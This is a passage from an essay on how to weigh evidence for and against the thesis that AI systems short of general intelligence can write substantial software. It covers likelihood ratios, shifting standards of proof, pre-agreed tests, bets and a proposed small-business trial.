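0.5 / (0.5d + 0.005(1 − d)) = 100 / (1 + 99d)

| Probability that the builder was general (d) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the positive thesis |
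|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99% |
| 1% | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 91% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 55% |

With 90% doubt that the system falls short of general intelligence, the program is no better as evidence than the captions. On these assumptions the ratio can't exceed 1/d, where d is that doubt, however impressive the program is. Someone who gives Claude Fable 5.2 a 50% chance of being general should at most double their odds on the positive thesis if it writes a whole operating system. A clumsier program of the same grade from GPT-5 would be stronger evidence for the thesis.

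Doubt about how much a human helped weakens the evidence in the same way. Both theses predict that a weak system and a good programmer can write a compiler together, so the more likely it is that the programmer did the crucial part, the less the compiler helps us decide between the theses.

### Unfair moves and their fair versions

Sceptics can keep the burden of proof on their opponents forever by raising the standard after each success. In 2025 a forum member declared that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Another member had heard of a chemist who got past a failed step in a synthesis thanks to a model's suggestion, and asked others for more cases. Someone then argued that the real question was whether models could produce insights as regularly as scientists do, since an occasional success could be luck, and the first member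 agreed. The member who had asked for cases replied, correctly, that this was a different position. The new position may be more interesting, but anyone who adopts it should first admit that the old claim was too strong.

People in the field call a more general version of this the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". Some of this is reasonable, even if it sounds stubborn. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, which is the negative thesis with chess in place of software. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing but play chess, and people were right to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

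Anyone who reacts to the C compiler by saying that writing compilers evidently doesn't take general intelligence is making the same inference, and has conceded, even if dismissively, that AI short of general intelligence can write compilers. It would be unfair to say instead that compilers were never real software.

A critic can also fairly reject a test after a machine passes it if the test turns out to be faulty, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. But a critic who would have counted a failure on the same test against the machine must also count a success in its favor.

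Some people respond to AI's successes by reconsidering their views instead of raising the standard of proof. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

Calling any successful system general is circular. In the worked example, it amounts to setting d to 100% after seeing the program, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1, so no program could count as evidence. The fair version of the argument uses evidence from other tasks, which can point either way. In January 2026, METR noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real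 kitchen was about two minutes. The coffee result doesn't matter under definitions of general intelligence that leave out physical skills. Computer use still does, and models' weakness at it is a reason to put d well below 100% for models of that period.

Enthusiasts use their own version of this trick when they count any output as software. Trained weights and spreadsheet formulas are both software in some sense, but the formulas refute the negative thesis only at grade 0. The opposite problem is a standard so subjective that nobody can meet it. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) notes that people can game standardised tests, and that anyone can say a work of art lacks real creativity. It proposes scientific discoveries as a middle ground, because a laboratory can confirm a prediction. The nearest equivalent for software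 is a program that a business has relied on for months.

Enthusiasts also demand proof of impossibility. The legal theorist Richard Gaskins summarised this kind of argument as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Tallinn answered it well in the 2011 emails. When Karnofsky suggested that narrow AI would make the institute's work obsolete, Tallinn replied that one can't just postulate this, any more than one can postulate that an asteroid will hit the earth this afternoon.

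The demand is fair when the other side really has claimed impossibility, as defenders of the negative thesis do. They owe a general argument, though it needn't be a mathematical proof. People also demand proof for the sake of safety. In a 2023 forum debate, one member wanted developers to prove rigorously that a more powerful system wouldn't wipe out humanity before being allowed to build it. The opponent put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5% to 15% but still thought that this was "way too high of a bar". Their disagreement about how much risk to accept was legitimate, but a developer's inability to prove a system safe is not evidence either way about whether the system can program.

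### Agreeing on a test first

In another part of that 2023 debate, someone asked a member who doubted that language models could be generally intelligent what would change their mind. The member proposed a software test in which an AI pursues a goal, such as writing an analytical program, and runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. The AI would have to notice the problem instead of faking a solution, derive the new theory it needs, solve any further problems that come up, and deliver a program about as good as a human programmer's. The member then added that isolated successes wouldn't count. AI would have to do this often, in most fields, and with little tailoring by people.

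This answer was honest and more specific than most in such debates. The questioner objected that very few living people could do all that without help, and compared it to asking whether someone can write a symphony. Another member pointed out that small successes should come before large ones, so anyone who waited for this one would change their mind late.

It would also be a poor test of the two theses. Most programmers could not pass it, though they write non-trivial software such as payroll systems. The member expected a language model to pass only if it was generally intelligent, so a success would have raised d along with the estimate of the model's programming ability. To separate the theses, a test has to measure generality and programming on different tasks.

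Others have used tests fixed in advance with some success. For First Proof, mathematicians from Stanford, Harvard and several other universities chose ten research-level problems whose solutions they had kept private. Entrants had a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have solved six. Anthropic (2026) called this the kind of evaluation the field needs, but added that it matters a lot how the entrants solved the problems. A test that fixes the tasks and the deadline should also specify how much human help is allowed.

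The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* lists reasons for taking one AI result in mathematics seriously: it was verifiably true and non-trivial, people had tried and failed to find it, and the AI reportedly worked autonomously and wasn't built for that problem. Most of these reasons would apply well to software, but the last would not, because a system built only to write software would be better evidence for the positive thesis than a general-purpose one.

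Agreeing on a family of tasks is safer than agreeing on one exact task. In 2023 the researcher Jessica Taylor published a word puzzle that models couldn't solve. She allowed that they might solve that exact prompt by 2025, but predicted that they would still fail at something similar that was easy for people. *2025 in AI predictions* records that she later marked this prediction as false and said she had underestimated the progress. The same post notes that "AGI" is becoming less useful as a term, so forecasters need to spell out what they mean. For example, *A Bear Case* predicted in 2025 that no known method would be enough to reach AGI, but people can't score that prediction if they can't agree whether AGI has arrived.

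Bets help too. The forum member who had declared that language models had produced no insights later suspected that much of their progress was an illusion, and expected METR's measurements to show this before time horizons reached eight hours. When METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, the member conceded a bet, asked where to send the money, and said that very short timelines to powerful AI now seemed more likely than not. The measurement was very uncertain, but both sides had agreed beforehand to settle the bet by it.

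To test N(2), the negative thesis for programs that take a person more than a day, the two sides could choose a model that does worse than the median skilled adult on a substantial share of tasks outside programming, and find 20 small businesses where nobody can program. Each business describes the software it wants in its own words and can complain about the results as often as it likes, but nobody who can program may help. A trial succeeds if the business still relies on the software three months later and independent programmers judge that it would have taken one of them more than a day to write.

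Since one success might come from hidden help, the two sides could agree that five successes would refute N(2). If the model's true success rate were 20%, it would fail all 20 trials only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), so 20 failures would be strong evidence that its rate is below 20%. They wouldn't prove N(2), which also covers every other model, and the sceptic would have to accept that before the trials began.
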